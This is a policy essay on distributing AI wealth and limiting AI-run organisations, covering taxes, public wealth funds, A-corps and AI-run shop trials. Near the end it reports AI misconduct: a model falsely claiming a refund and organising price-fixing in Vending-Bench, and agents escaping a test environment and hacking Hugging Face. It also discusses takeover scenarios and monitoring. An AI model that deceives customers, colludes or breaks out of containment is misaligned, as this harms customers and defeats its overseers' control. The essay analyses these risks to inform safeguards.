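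Countries can tax AI services that foreign companies sell to their residents. This could work fairly well even if only one country did it, because a company that moved its data centres would still owe the tax unless it stopped selling to that country's residents. Political pressure is a bigger obstacle. In June 2025, Canada abandoned its 3% tax on large digital companies after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Countries would be harder to threaten if they introduced the same tax together.

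Such taxes would still raise little in countries that lost export jobs and bought little AI. Governments could instead share the levy internationally, as the Windfall Clause was meant to do with profits. A 20% levy on $9 trillion of AI output would raise $1.8 trillion, or about $220 a year for each person in the world. That would barely matter to most Americans but would add a lot to people's incomes in the poorest countries.

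Recipients in other countries would have even less power over the US government than American citizens would, since they couldn't vote in its elections or sue in its courts. In early 2025, the US government cancelled more than 80% of its main foreign aid agency's programmes in about seven weeks. A treaty could make international payments somewhat safer by having companies pay a fixed part of the levy directly into an international fund rather than through the US budget. The best time to negotiate this treaty would be while AI companies still need other countries' customers, chip factories and electricity.

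## Giving citizens ownership of AI capital

A tax-funded dividend lasts only as long as the government keeps collecting the tax and paying it out. Several proposals from 2026 would instead have the public own part of the AI companies, usually through a public wealth fund whose returns go to citizens. Besides receiving income, shareholders can vote on who runs a company and choose whether to sell their shares. The proposals differ a lot in how many of these powers citizens would get.

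### OpenAI's public wealth fund

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a fund meant to give every citizen a stake in growth from AI, including people who own no shares today. The proposal appears in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), where OpenAI describes its policy ideas as "early and exploratory".

According to a passage that Futurism quotes, the fund could invest in long-term, diversified assets, covering both AI companies and the many firms that use AI. The public would then share in gains that a levy on AI companies might miss. The returns "could be distributed directly to citizens", but this wording does not require any payments. OpenAI says only that policymakers and AI companies should work out together where the first assets would come from.

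*Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, from OpenAI's non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, lists as open questions how schemes to give citizens ownership of AI capital would be financed, who would administer them and what risks they might create. It names the funds of Norway and Alaska as possible models, but Norway spends its returns on public services, while Alaska pays residents in cash.

AI companies could seed the fund with their own shares. In talks with the Trump administration, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other executives proposed that each leading American AI company give 5% of its equity to a fund like Alaska's, according to a *Financial Times* report summarized in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026). The talks were at an early stage, and a deal might need an act of Congress.

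Suppose a company worth $1.4 trillion, slightly less than Anthropic at its public offering, gave the fund 5% of its shares. The stake would be worth $70 billion, or about $260 for each of 270 million American adults. If the fund paid out 4% of the stake's value each year, each adult would get about $10 a year. To pay each adult $1,000 a year from the same 5% stake, the company would have to be worth about $135 trillion, which is more than the world economy produces in a year.

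The US government's 21% corporate tax already gives it a larger claim on AI companies' future profits than a 5% stake would, so a stake of that size would add little to people's income. The better reason to want one is influence over the companies.

### Other plans for a public stake

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a much larger stake. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced in June 2026, would impose a one-time 50% tax, paid in shares, on the largest AI companies. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sanders' office, estimates that paying out 5% of the fund each year would give everyone in America more than $1,000. Seven commissioners would vote the shares and could block decisions that hurt the public. Sanders told reporters that he wanted people to be able to "stand up and say no" to harmful AI (Roll Call, 2026).

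The payments would gradually weaken that veto. Most AI companies pay small dividends or none, so the fund would have to sell shares to raise the cash. If it sold 5% of its remaining shares every year, its stake would fall from 50% to less than 25% within 14 years.

If AI companies lost value, the fund would lose as much as any other shareholder, and people's payments would shrink. Sanders's office says that the companies would bear the losses and the federal government would not, which is true in that the government would have paid nothing for the shares.

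The commission is also a clear case of burden shifting. The president would nominate its seven members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. These seven people would hold half the shares in every large AI company. The Trump administration has argued in court that presidents can fire members of independent commissions, so this one might not stay independent.

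Sanders's bill had no cosponsors when he introduced it, but President Trump has also spoken of giving the public "pieces" of AI companies, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Administration Reportedly In Talks For U.S. Government Stake In OpenAI*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supported doing this through a wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred to put the shares into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for American children (Fortune, 2026).

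The government has made far more progress in acquiring shares for itself. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, counted federal stakes in 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. A Cato analyst told CBS that the administration had acquired them without congressional approval, and compared the government to a referee with a stake in the teams. A government that owned part of OpenAI might hesitate to impose a safety rule that would lower the company's share price. The subheading of Zuckerman's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026) suggests that the companies may want a public stake partly as insurance against regulation.

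In August 2025, the government paid $8.9 billion for the largest of these holdings, about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel. The stake's value rose to as much as $61 billion and then fell to about $41 billion within weeks, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. Futurism objects that OpenAI's fund would expose people's welfare to this kind of boom and bust. A fund could soften the swings by holding many kinds of assets and basing its payments on its average value over several years. But the federal portfolio has no chief investment officer and pays citizens nothing directly.

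Anthropic announced a private version in October 2026. If shareholders approve, it would put 5% of its shares into a company-owned fund, The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) reports. The board could add another 2% each time the company's value rose by 50% above a baseline. If those increases compound, a tenfold rise would bring the total to 15%. The fund might give to non-profits or pay "specific populations" directly, but Anthropic had yet to explain who would choose them, according to Boston 25 News' *AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth*.

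Elon Musk recommended that Anthropic give the shares directly to the public. He then promised every child in America one share of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Each share was worth about $146 at the time.

### Income, votes and the right to sell

In *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026), Trammell and Ho of the research organization Epoch AI arrange such proposals by how much control they give citizens over capital. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI and robots that can do nearly all human work.)

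Charity is the weakest option for citizens, because the owners of AI decide what to give. A universal basic income is slightly better, because citizens can vote for politicians who tax and regulate AI companies. A sovereign wealth fund adds shareholder votes, which the state casts, and it keeps receiving dividends even if a company moves abroad. Under universal basic capital, each citizen owns shares personally, so people can cast their shareholder votes and collect their income without going through the state.

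The deliberately extreme proposal at the far end of the scale is for citizens to own actual machines, each with a kill switch its owner could use. People could then stop production, much as workers do in a strike. Trammell and Ho admit that this could be very dangerous if done badly, and anyone who hacked the switches could also stop the economy.

| Proposal | Who would hold the shares | Who would vote them | What citizens would get |
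|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fund | A company that Anthropic owns | Not yet announced | Whatever the fund decided to give |
| Existing federal stakes | The government | The government, which has agreed to vote mostly with the board in Intel's case | Nothing directly |
| OpenAI's fund | A public fund | Not settled | Possibly a share of the returns |
| Sanders's fund | A public fund | Seven commissioners | A yearly payment, and indirect influence through elections |
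| AI shares in Trump Accounts | Children, probably through investment funds | Probably the funds' managers | Savings they could use or sell as adults |
| Musk's pledge | Children | Not yet announced | One share each, on terms not yet announced |

Trammell and Ho suggest that workers' leverage may have helped democracy and the welfare state spread after the Industrial Revolution, so citizens may need control over capital to replace that leverage. They add that this view may be too pessimistic, since every rich country supports elderly and disabled people whose labour has little market value.

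That is some comfort, but most workers have their own reasons to protect pensions, because they expect to grow old and their parents are already old. The owner of a robot company doesn't expect to become an unemployed claims handler, and so lacks a similar reason to protect the incomes of people who lose their jobs.

The public could own a valuable stake in Meta, OpenAI or Anthropic and still have almost no say in the company's decisions. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61% of the votes at Meta through a special class of shares, so a public fund with 5% of the company in ordinary shares would have about 2% of the votes. OpenAI's non-profit parent appoints the company's board, and Anthropic gave a trust the power to choose most of its directors.

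A share can also give control without income. In 2025, the US government obtained a "golden share" in US Steel, which gives the president a veto over decisions such as moving jobs abroad but pays no dividends. An AI transition plan could call for a similar share in AI companies to give the public influence over them, with the veto held by a body that answers to citizens rather than by the president alone.

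Citizens who are free to sell their capital may lose the control it gives them. In 1992, Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people needed money and sold their vouchers cheaply, and ownership soon became concentrated among managers and wealthy investors. Each citizen started with more control than a member of a public fund has, but most had lost it within a few years. For this reason, Trammell and Ho mention limits on selling as an option for universal basic capital.

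A large fund can also earn higher returns than individuals can. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell cites the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the richest American universities earned the highest returns on their endowments between 1980 and 2010, because they could hire better managers and buy assets closed to small investors.

A plan could combine the two approaches. A public fund would own the shares and pay everyone equally, and nobody could sell their claim on it. Each citizen would direct an equal part of the fund's votes, so no commission would control it. People who didn't want to study 500 shareholder resolutions a year could delegate their votes to an AI representative or a citizens' assembly.

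### What Alaska protected and what it didn't

The Alaska Permanent Fund shows how such an arrangement can keep politicians from spending the principal. In 1976, after oil was discovered at Prudhoe Bay, voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of mineral royalties into a permanent fund. The state can invest the principal but can't spend it without another constitutional amendment, which would need the support of two-thirds of both houses of the legislature and a majority of voters.

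The constitution doesn't protect the fund's earnings in the same way. The dividend comes out of these earnings, which legislators can spend by an ordinary majority. The state followed its dividend formula every year from 1982 until the governor's veto in 2016, after oil prices had fallen and the government had run short of money.

The cut was meant to be an emergency measure, but legislators have paid less than the formula amount in most years since. Since 2018, the law has limited their annual withdrawals to about 5% of the fund's average value, which they divide between public services and the dividend. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 on a promise to restore the full dividend, but the 2025 payment was $1,000, compared with well over $3,000 under the old formula. Meanwhile, the fund grew from about $53 billion in 2016 to more than $80 billion.

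The constitutional rule protected the capital but not the citizens' income from it, even though they had elected a governor who campaigned on this issue. A national fund would need constitutional protection for both its principal and the citizens' share of its returns.

In the US, shares in people's own names would have more legal protection because the government must pay compensation when it takes private property. Such protection isn't guaranteed everywhere. In 2008, Argentina took over roughly $25 billion in private pension accounts and moved the savers into the state system.

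### Does owning capital preserve power?

Even a perfectly protected fund might lose its importance if the economy grew very fast. Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, compares humans who live on their investments with the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats controlled politics and owned most of the capital, which industry needed in huge amounts, but they still lost most of their relative power within one or two centuries.

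Millidge argues that AI may create new kinds of capital that today's owners don't have, as happened when wealth moved from land to factories and railways. In Millidge's view, index funds wouldn't solve this, because they mostly hold established companies, while much of the growth happens in new firms that can pay for their expansion out of profits without selling many shares.

Investors also can't capture everything a new business earns. Landlords knew how much wheat a field would yield and could set the rent to take nearly all the surplus, but they couldn't predict what a cotton mill on that field would earn, so the mill's owner kept much of the gain. Millidge expects AI agents to build up their own capital in this way, then reinvest it.

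The losses compound, at a rate that depends on their size. Suppose the economy doubles every year and today's owners capture 99% of their proportional share of the growth. Their wealth grows by 99% a year, and after ten years they still own about 95% of everything. If they capture only half of that share, they own less than 6% after ten years. Millidge thinks existing owners probably capture less than half of new value today, though he offers no data for this.

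His last reason applies even if people keep all their shares. Managers know far more about a company than its shareholders do, and an investor with small stakes in thousands of firms has little reason to study any of them. This gap in knowledge would be much wider if AI ran the firms, and people could remain the legal owners of companies they no longer understood.

Commenters on the LessWrong version of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* debated its historical comparison. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others answered that this counts only the families who survived, not the many who lost their land to revolution, conquest or reform.

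British history partly supports both sides. According to the historian W. D. Rubinstein, landowners made up more than half of Britain's richest people until about 1880, a century after industrialization began. They then declined, and much of the reason was cheap grain from America and politics, including higher inheritance taxes. Owning land, the old form of capital, preserved wealth for several generations, which would be a long time for a transition plan. But if AI speeds up growth as much as Plan A assumes, a century of change might take ten years.

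The best objection came from another commenter and is close to the sceptics' reply to Kulveit. If AI systems faithfully serve their owners, the commenter argued, it will be as if most of the new industrialists had worked for the aristocrats. Owners will also have no trouble understanding their companies, because their own AIs will explain the companies to them.

If alignment works, the distribution of capital could stay the same for a very long time. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarizes an argument by the blogger No Set Gauge that everyone will have equally good AI investment advisers and therefore earn the same rate of return. Nobody could get rich by working or by starting a company, so people who entered this economy with nothing would stay at the bottom. A public stake would be more valuable under these conditions, because a 5% share today might still be 5% in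 a hundred years.

Another reply was that property might not survive, because very powerful AI could abolish it. No ownership scheme can prevent that, so a fund depends on safeguards against takeover.

### Keeping up with new companies

Millidge's argument is a good reason not to seed a fund only once. If OpenAI and Anthropic each gave 5% today and a new company overtook both in 2030, the public would own none of the new company. Sanders's tax avoids this because it would also apply to any new company once its annual AI sales reached $200 million, according to Newsday (2026). However, companies that would lose half their ownership at a fixed threshold would have a strong incentive to keep sales just below it, split into several firms or move abroad. A small yearly contribution would be harder to avoid, and companies would have less reason to try.

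Sweden tried something similar. In 1975 Rudolf Meidner, an economist for the country's main trade union confederation, proposed that larger companies issue new shares every year, worth 20% of their profits, to funds run on behalf of workers. The funds would eventually have owned most of Swedish industry. Business leaders campaigned hard against the plan, parliament passed a much weaker version in 1983, and the government that took office in 1991 began winding up the funds. A contribution of 1% a year might attract less resistance, but it would still need constitutional protection to survive a government that opposed it.

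Countries without large AI companies of their own can't demand shares from foreign ones, but they can buy them. Norway's sovereign wealth fund already owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, including stakes in most of the big technology companies. Buying shares is expensive, but it doesn't require a treaty or break trade rules.

All these funds depend on the new companies having shares to contribute and humans who own the rest. An organization that AI systems ran for themselves might have no shares and no human owners. Millidge therefore proposes preventing AI systems from gaining the ability to copy themselves, make deals and support themselves financially without human control.

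## Limits on organizations run entirely by AI

A fully automated organization is a firm or other legal entity in which no human makes the operating decisions. It may still have human owners who collect the profits, but it doesn't need human workers or managers. If it sells mainly to other automated firms, it doesn't need human customers either.

### The production web

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) describes a scenario in which organizations run entirely by AI could come to make up much of the economy. Software companies develop AI assistants that help managers make decisions. Managers soon let the assistants direct their staff, and firms in nearly every industry automate one level of management after another, sometimes including the chief executive. At first, most people benefit. Goods get cheaper, and some of those who lose their jobs receive enough severance pay to retire. Firms that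 keep human workers can't match their rivals' prices, so they automate or close.

The automated firms prefer to trade with one another because they can close a deal much faster than a human could. Eventually a group of them in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing can supply all its own needs. A robot factory might buy steel from a mill, which buys ore from a mine, which buys its robots from the factory. Critch and Russell call such a group a production web.

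The AI-run companies pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status, which their software learned by imitating human executives. While they depend on human customers, these goals lead them to make things people want. Once they no longer do, they have no commercial reason to leave people enough farmland or drinking water. Regulators can't find records that a human could follow, and even the companies' directors can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they rely on these companies for their basic needs. At best, people shut the companies down and endure decades of economic disruption.

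*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) retells a scenario in which several governments pass laws requiring human oversight of major business decisions, but only after automated companies control most manufacturing. Limits would be much easier to adopt before people depended on these companies.

Critch and Russell say little about shareholders. If people own the mine, the mill and the factory, they can take out the profits and spend them on food and holidays, so the web will have human customers. The danger is greatest if the companies have no human owners or the owners can no longer make the companies pay them. Company law could help with both problems.

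### Could a company have no humans at all?

Delaware requires every director of a corporation to be a "natural person", meaning a human. But one director is enough, and a board can delegate nearly all its work. A corporation could therefore have a single human director while an AI made every business decision.

Directors have some legal duty to oversee their company. In 2019, Delaware's supreme court let a shareholder sue the directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell after contaminated products killed three people, because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. However, directors owe this duty to the company and its shareholders, so if an AI ran a company lawfully and profitably, the shareholders would have few grounds to sue.

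Limited liability companies (LLCs) are more flexible, and Delaware doesn't require their managers to be human. In articles published in 2014 and 2015, the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that existing law might even allow an LLC with no human members, as an LLC's owners are called. It would work like this:

1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person writes an operating agreement, the private contract that governs the company, which commits it to doing whatever a particular piece of software decides.
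3. The person gives the company money and other assets.
4. The person resigns. Under the agreement, the company continues without any members.

The software would then effectively control a company that could own property, sign contracts and sue, even though no law treats the software as a person. Many states dissolve an LLC that has had no members for 90 days, but Bayern argued that under some statutes the operating agreement could override this rule. Two LLCs might also avoid dissolution by owning each other.

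Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written about the legal status of autonomous systems, doubted that courts would read the statutes this way, since legislators wrote them for businesses that people own. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, took the possibility seriously. *How to Count AIs* recounts that he argued for banning businesses run by algorithms because they would be useful mostly for crime, and that he worried they would move to whichever jurisdiction regulated them least. Bayern defended his argument in 2019, and no court seems to have settled the question.

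Lawmakers could close this gap without waiting for a court. A law could require every company to have at least one human owner at the end of its chain of ownership, so two companies that owned only each other wouldn't qualify. The state could dissolve a company that went 90 days without a human owner and put its assets into a public wealth fund. To enforce this, officials would have to know who owns each company. Many American states let people form an LLC without disclosing its owners, and in 2025 the federal government exempted companies created in the US from reporting their owners.

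### Laws that deny AI legal personhood

A legal person is anything that can have rights and duties under the law, such as owning property or being sued. At least nine US states have passed or considered laws denying this status to AI, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Idaho enacted the first in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024.

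Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars governmental entities from granting or recognizing legal personhood in AI, animals, plants, rivers or the weather. The chapter's definition of legal personhood (Utah Code, 2024) includes the rights of "a person other than an individual", so officials can't give an AI a company's legal status either. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, points out in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) that the rule binds the courts as well as the legislature. The group argues that the law violates the separation of powers, and its case was still pending in June 2026.

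These laws would do little to stop a production web. A corporation run by AI is already a legal person, so it can own a mine in its own name without anyone recognizing the AI as a person.

*H. B. No. 469*, a bill in the Ohio General Assembly, would bar AI systems from serving as an officer, director or manager of any company, and would void any such appointment. AI could not legally own property, including bank accounts and digital assets. Anything it generated would belong to the person or company responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. The owner or user would be responsible for any harm the system caused, and couldn't escape liability just by calling it "aligned". Courts could also hold a parent company liable if it had deliberately left an AI subsidiary with too little money to pay damages.

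The Ohio bill is fairly close to one suggestion from Kulveit and colleagues, who worry that some AI systems may "effectively own themselves" and suggest restricting AI ownership of assets and participation in markets. The bill would make self-ownership legally impossible, but it wouldn't limit participation in markets. An AI could still buy and sell continually, as long as a human held the title of manager.

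Lawmakers could limit automated firms' participation in markets by reducing their speed advantage, for example with a 24-hour wait on any contract worth more than $1 million between two companies. Automated firms would then have less reason to avoid partners whose managers need time to read a contract. Stock market regulators set a precedent when they introduced new automatic pauses in trading after the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading algorithms helped wipe out about $1 trillion in value within minutes. A general waiting period would also slow useful trade, so the rule might make sense only for industries that a production web would need, such as mining and construction.

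The Ohio bill is unlikely to pass soon. Its sponsor, Thad Claggett, chairs the House committee considering it. After the November 2026 election, he said none of the committee's AI bills was ready for a vote, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*. Lawmakers have until mid-December to act.

Other states have had mixed results. Oklahoma's House passed its personhood bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, but it stalled in the Senate, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). AI Law Wiki's *Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that Tennessee's governor signed a similar bill, although The Regulatory Review still listed it as pending in June. The White House intervened against a bill in Missouri, according to The Daily Signal's *White House Strong-Arms 2 More States on AI*.

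Legislators mostly have other reasons for supporting these laws. Oklahoma's sponsor wanted to stop companies from blaming their AI for a car crash (Public Radio Tulsa, *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, 2026). Tennessee's sponsors did mention companies that had appointed robots as chief executives (Tennessee House GOP, *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths*, 2026).

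In his Regulatory Review essay, Tony Rost objects that the bills permanently settle an open scientific question about AI consciousness. He suggests that they expire after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that a major scientific finding trigger a review. But a state can bar AI from owning property to protect people's influence, whether or not AI is conscious. Automatic expiry would be risky, because in ten years automated companies might be rich enough to lobby against renewal. A mandatory review would be safer, since the ban would stay in force unless legislators voted to change it.

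### A-corps

*How to Count AIs*, published in March 2026, takes nearly the opposite approach. The legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein would let AI run companies, but only as "algorithmic corporations", or A-corps, which always have identifiable human owners.

Their main concern is that victims of AI often won't know whom to sue. In their opening example, an AI agent offers to speed up its user's home internet, and the user taps "Yes". The agent creates 17 copies of itself and consults agents from several other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because one of these agents used a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one was responsible.

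An A-corp would work as follows:

1. A human sets up the A-corp and discloses that they own it. If they sell it, the sale takes effect only once the new owner is on the public record.
2. The owner gives an AI manager a master key, a secret code that lets it spend the A-corp's money, sign contracts and settle lawsuits.
3. The manager issues weaker keys to other AIs. One might let an AI inspect network settings without changing them, and another might let it spend up to $100.
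4. Banks and suppliers check each key against a national registry in a fraction of a second. A purchase above the key's limit fails, much like a credit card payment above the cardholder's limit.
5. If an AI using one of these keys causes harm, the victim sues the A-corp. It can't defend itself by arguing that a subordinate AI exceeded its authority.

The owners would normally risk only what they had invested. Courts could make them pay more if they had underfunded the A-corp, mixed its money with their own, used the A-corp for fraud, or ordered the harmful act themselves.

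Arbel, Goldstein and Salib also expect A-corps to influence AI directly. An AI needs money and computing power whatever its goal, so a fine hinders it. The AI manager therefore has a reason to obey the law and to give powerful keys only to AIs that share its goals. Managers will make mistakes, but badly run A-corps will lose their money and close. None of this requires AI to be conscious or to fear punishment.

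One proposal is to eventually make registration compulsory for AI agents that take significant actions in public, because someone hit by an AI-driven car has no chance to check its credentials beforehand, and some businesses would prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. Businesses would therefore have to verify an agent's registration, much as banks must verify their customers' identities. A milder law could cover only high-risk fields such as finance and healthcare.

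The registry could also help counter gradual disempowerment. Statisticians could use it to estimate how much of the economy AI runs, which they can't do today, and tax authorities would know which companies to look at.

Limited liability is a weaker part of the design. Someone could set up 1,000 A-corps with $1,000 in each, and a person harmed by one of them who had $500,000 in medical bills would recover very little. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib expect the cost of registering and funding A-corps to discourage this, and courts could sometimes make the owner pay from other assets. Compulsory insurance, like the kind drivers must have, would protect victims more reliably.

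### Would A-corps hasten disempowerment?

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib accept that successful A-corps would accumulate resources, which could leave AI in control of a large part of the economy. But they argue that without A-corps, much of the money from automation may go instead to the few companies that develop AI. Governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the proceeds. Such a tax might do less economic damage than a tax on wages, because AIs presumably won't work less in response. Voters could also ban A-corps from critical industries or let them grow only if they had a good record.

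This is a convincing reason to prefer registered AI companies to anonymous agents. However, preventing gradual disempowerment would then depend on elections and redistribution, and A-corps would have money to influence both.

The human owner of an A-corp could keep all the profits, but Arbel, Goldstein and Salib note that the owner of a successful A-corp might do better by offering its AI workers a "salary" in the form of company resources to spend on goals of their own. If so, the most successful owners might be those who left the most to their AIs, and the human share of the economy could shrink even though every company had a human owner.

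Lawmakers could prevent some of this by requiring A-corps to pay out most of their profits. American real estate investment trusts have to distribute at least 90% of their taxable income to shareholders to keep their tax advantages. A similar rule would keep money flowing from automated companies to people, who would spend it on things they want. But it would also slow the companies' growth, so they would lose ground to foreign rivals that could reinvest all their profits.

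### How close are AI-run businesses?

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI by having it run businesses, began a trial called Project Vend in 2025. For about a month, the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. Claude sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and passed up an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15 online. It also gave Anthropic's employees a discount, although nearly all its customers worked there.

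Later that year, newer models ran the shop with better cost-tracking tools and an AI chief executive to supervise. The business expanded to New York and London and mostly stopped losing money, but the agents were still easy to mislead. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions until an employee pointed out that US law had banned onion futures since 1958. A similar machine in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom lost more than $1,000 after journalists persuaded it to give things away, including a PlayStation 5.

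Andon Labs also runs a simulation, Vending-Bench 2, in which a model starts with $500 and manages vending machines for a year. Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished with an average of about $5,500 in late 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make around $63,000. Opus 4.6 got its result partly by falsely telling a customer it had sent a refund, and in a version with competitors it organized price-fixing. A human shopkeeper who did these things could face a lawsuit or prosecution, so somebody needs to be answerable when an AI does them.

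In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco with an AI manager that advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and chose human staff. The same month, it opened a café in Stockholm where people made the coffee and an AI called Mona managed nearly everything else. After a few weeks, the café had made about $5,700 in sales but had less than $5,000 left of a budget of about $21,000, the Associated Press reported. Much of the money went on setting up the café, but Mona had also ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves.

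None of these businesses was close to joining a production web. A human-run company was legally responsible for each one, and people did the physical work. However, newer models are already available, so the results probably understate what AI can do now. The San Francisco shop and the café also resemble the beginning of Critch and Russell's story, in which AI replaces managers before it replaces staff.

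### What should a rule measure?

A law could require a human director, a minimum share of human decisions, or a human who is liable for harm. A firm could comply with each of these in name only.

| Requirement | How a firm could comply in name only | What would make this harder |
|---|---|---|
| A human director | Pay someone who sits on thousands of boards to sign whatever the AI recommends | A limit on how many boards one person can join |
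| A minimum share of human decisions | Leave people thousands of trivial choices, or split a large contract into small ones | A short list of decisions that only people can make |
| Human liability | Name an owner who has no money | Compulsory insurance, and checks on who really receives the profits |

People already abuse director requirements. In the late 1990s, a British court disqualified a resident of the Channel island of Sark who had been a director of more than 1,300 companies, too many for him to have supervised. An automated firm could hire a similar director cheaply, and the AI would prepare all the paperwork.

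The share of decisions made by humans is an unreliable measure of their control over a company. If people chose 9,000 office chairs and an AI chose 1,000 factory sites, the company could report that humans made 90% of its decisions. A better rule would reserve for people the decisions that determine whether they could regain control. These might include changing the AI's goals, creating a subsidiary, issuing shares and selling the company. Most firms make such decisions only a few times a year, so people would have time to consider them properly.

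Liability is the hardest requirement to satisfy with a formality, because an insurer that has to pay for accidents will want to know how the company operates. But liability covers only harm that a court recognizes. Nobody could sue a production web that obeyed every safety law and paid every bill while using more and more land and energy for purposes no human chose.

A transition plan would also need to look at the economy as a whole. Statistical agencies already publish tables showing how much each industry sells to every other industry and to households. If large companies also had to report which of their suppliers and customers were fully automated, the agencies could estimate how much production never reaches a person, directly or indirectly. Governments could authorize a payout rule in advance, to take effect once that share passed a set level. Some production that seems to serve nobody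 would be investment in making goods for people later, so a single year above that level shouldn't trigger the rule.

A single country could require human owners, insurance and that a few decisions be reserved for humans without making its companies much less competitive. It could also apply these rules to any foreign company that sold goods there or used its data centres, which is how Arbel, Goldstein and Salib would discourage A-corps from moving to countries with weaker laws. But a production web whose companies traded only with each other wouldn't need access to the country's market, so stopping one abroad would take an international agreement.

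## How the provisions fit with safeguards against AI takeover and misuse

Governments may need an international agreement anyway to prevent an AI takeover, and the inspectors who count chips under that agreement could also supply the figures for an AI tax. Other provisions work against the safeguards. For example, developers who retrain a model to be loyal to its user might also undo its training to refuse requests for help with a bioweapon.

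### Counting chips for a treaty and a tax

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that companies could declare. The initial equipment for verifying a deal like Plan A would cost less than $10 billion, and verification might add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. A tax authority could then charge companies for their chips without counting the chips itself.

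Some levies would need more than treaty records. Plan A keeps customers' use of AI private, so a tax on the value of tokens would also need sales records.

A tax on chips would also give the government a reason to want more of them. Suppose it charges $1,000 a year for each of 10 million chips and pays the resulting $10 billion to citizens. If a treaty then cuts the number to 8 million, the dividend falls by a fifth, and voters have a reason to oppose the treaty. Auctioned permits, like those in Plan A, would reduce this conflict because scarcer permits sell for more. The dividend would stay the same if the price of a permit rose by 25%.

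### Human approval and agents that exceed their authority

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents when they exploited previously unknown software flaws to escape their test environment, then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic later found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). If an agent needs a person's approval to connect to an outside network, spend money or delete records, it has fewer chances to do this kind of damage.

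Requiring human approval only helps if the agent can't act without it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't ask for permission, and OpenAI admitted it hadn't been monitoring the model that escaped, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A law that reserves decisions for humans would therefore need software to enforce it, such as the A-corp keys that make a purchase fail if it exceeds the AI's limit.

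*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) links the incident to the company's work on stronger monitoring and containment. The new monitoring takes about 20% more computing power, and OpenAI now requires it for its most capable training runs. Companies will evidently accept a considerable burden after an obvious failure. Gradual disempowerment may never produce a failure that obvious, so safeguards against it will probably need legal backing sooner.

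Preventing takeover and preserving human influence also require different kinds of review. Suppose an AI that manages a city's budget asks to move $40 million from parks to roads. A security reviewer would approve the request if it was genuine and within the AI's authority. To preserve human influence, somebody also has to ask whether residents would rather keep the parks. A takeover safeguard might not need a human reviewer, since Plan A would have independently trained AIs monitor one another. These AIs might catch a rogue agent faster than a person could, but they would not keep people involved in the decision.

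### Should AI own anything?

An AI that escaped its developers' control would need computing power to keep running, and might have to rent it. A ban on AI-held assets, like the one in Ohio's bill, would make renting harder if banks and cloud providers had to verify that a human or a human-owned company was responsible for each account. The AI could still steal a password or pay someone to open an account, so the ban would probably only slow it down.

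In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who also helped design A-corps, argue for letting AIs own property and enforce contracts. They say an AI without these rights has little to lose by fighting people, and that profitable trade with people would give it a reason to keep the peace. If they are right, barring AIs from holding assets could make takeover more likely.

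Letting AIs build up property would reduce the risk of takeover partly by accepting gradual disempowerment. Barring them from doing so seems better for now, because lawmakers could lift the bar later much more easily than they could confiscate wealth that AIs had already built up.

### AI-assisted coups

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine a danger somewhere between takeover and misuse, in which a few people seize power using AI that obeys them.

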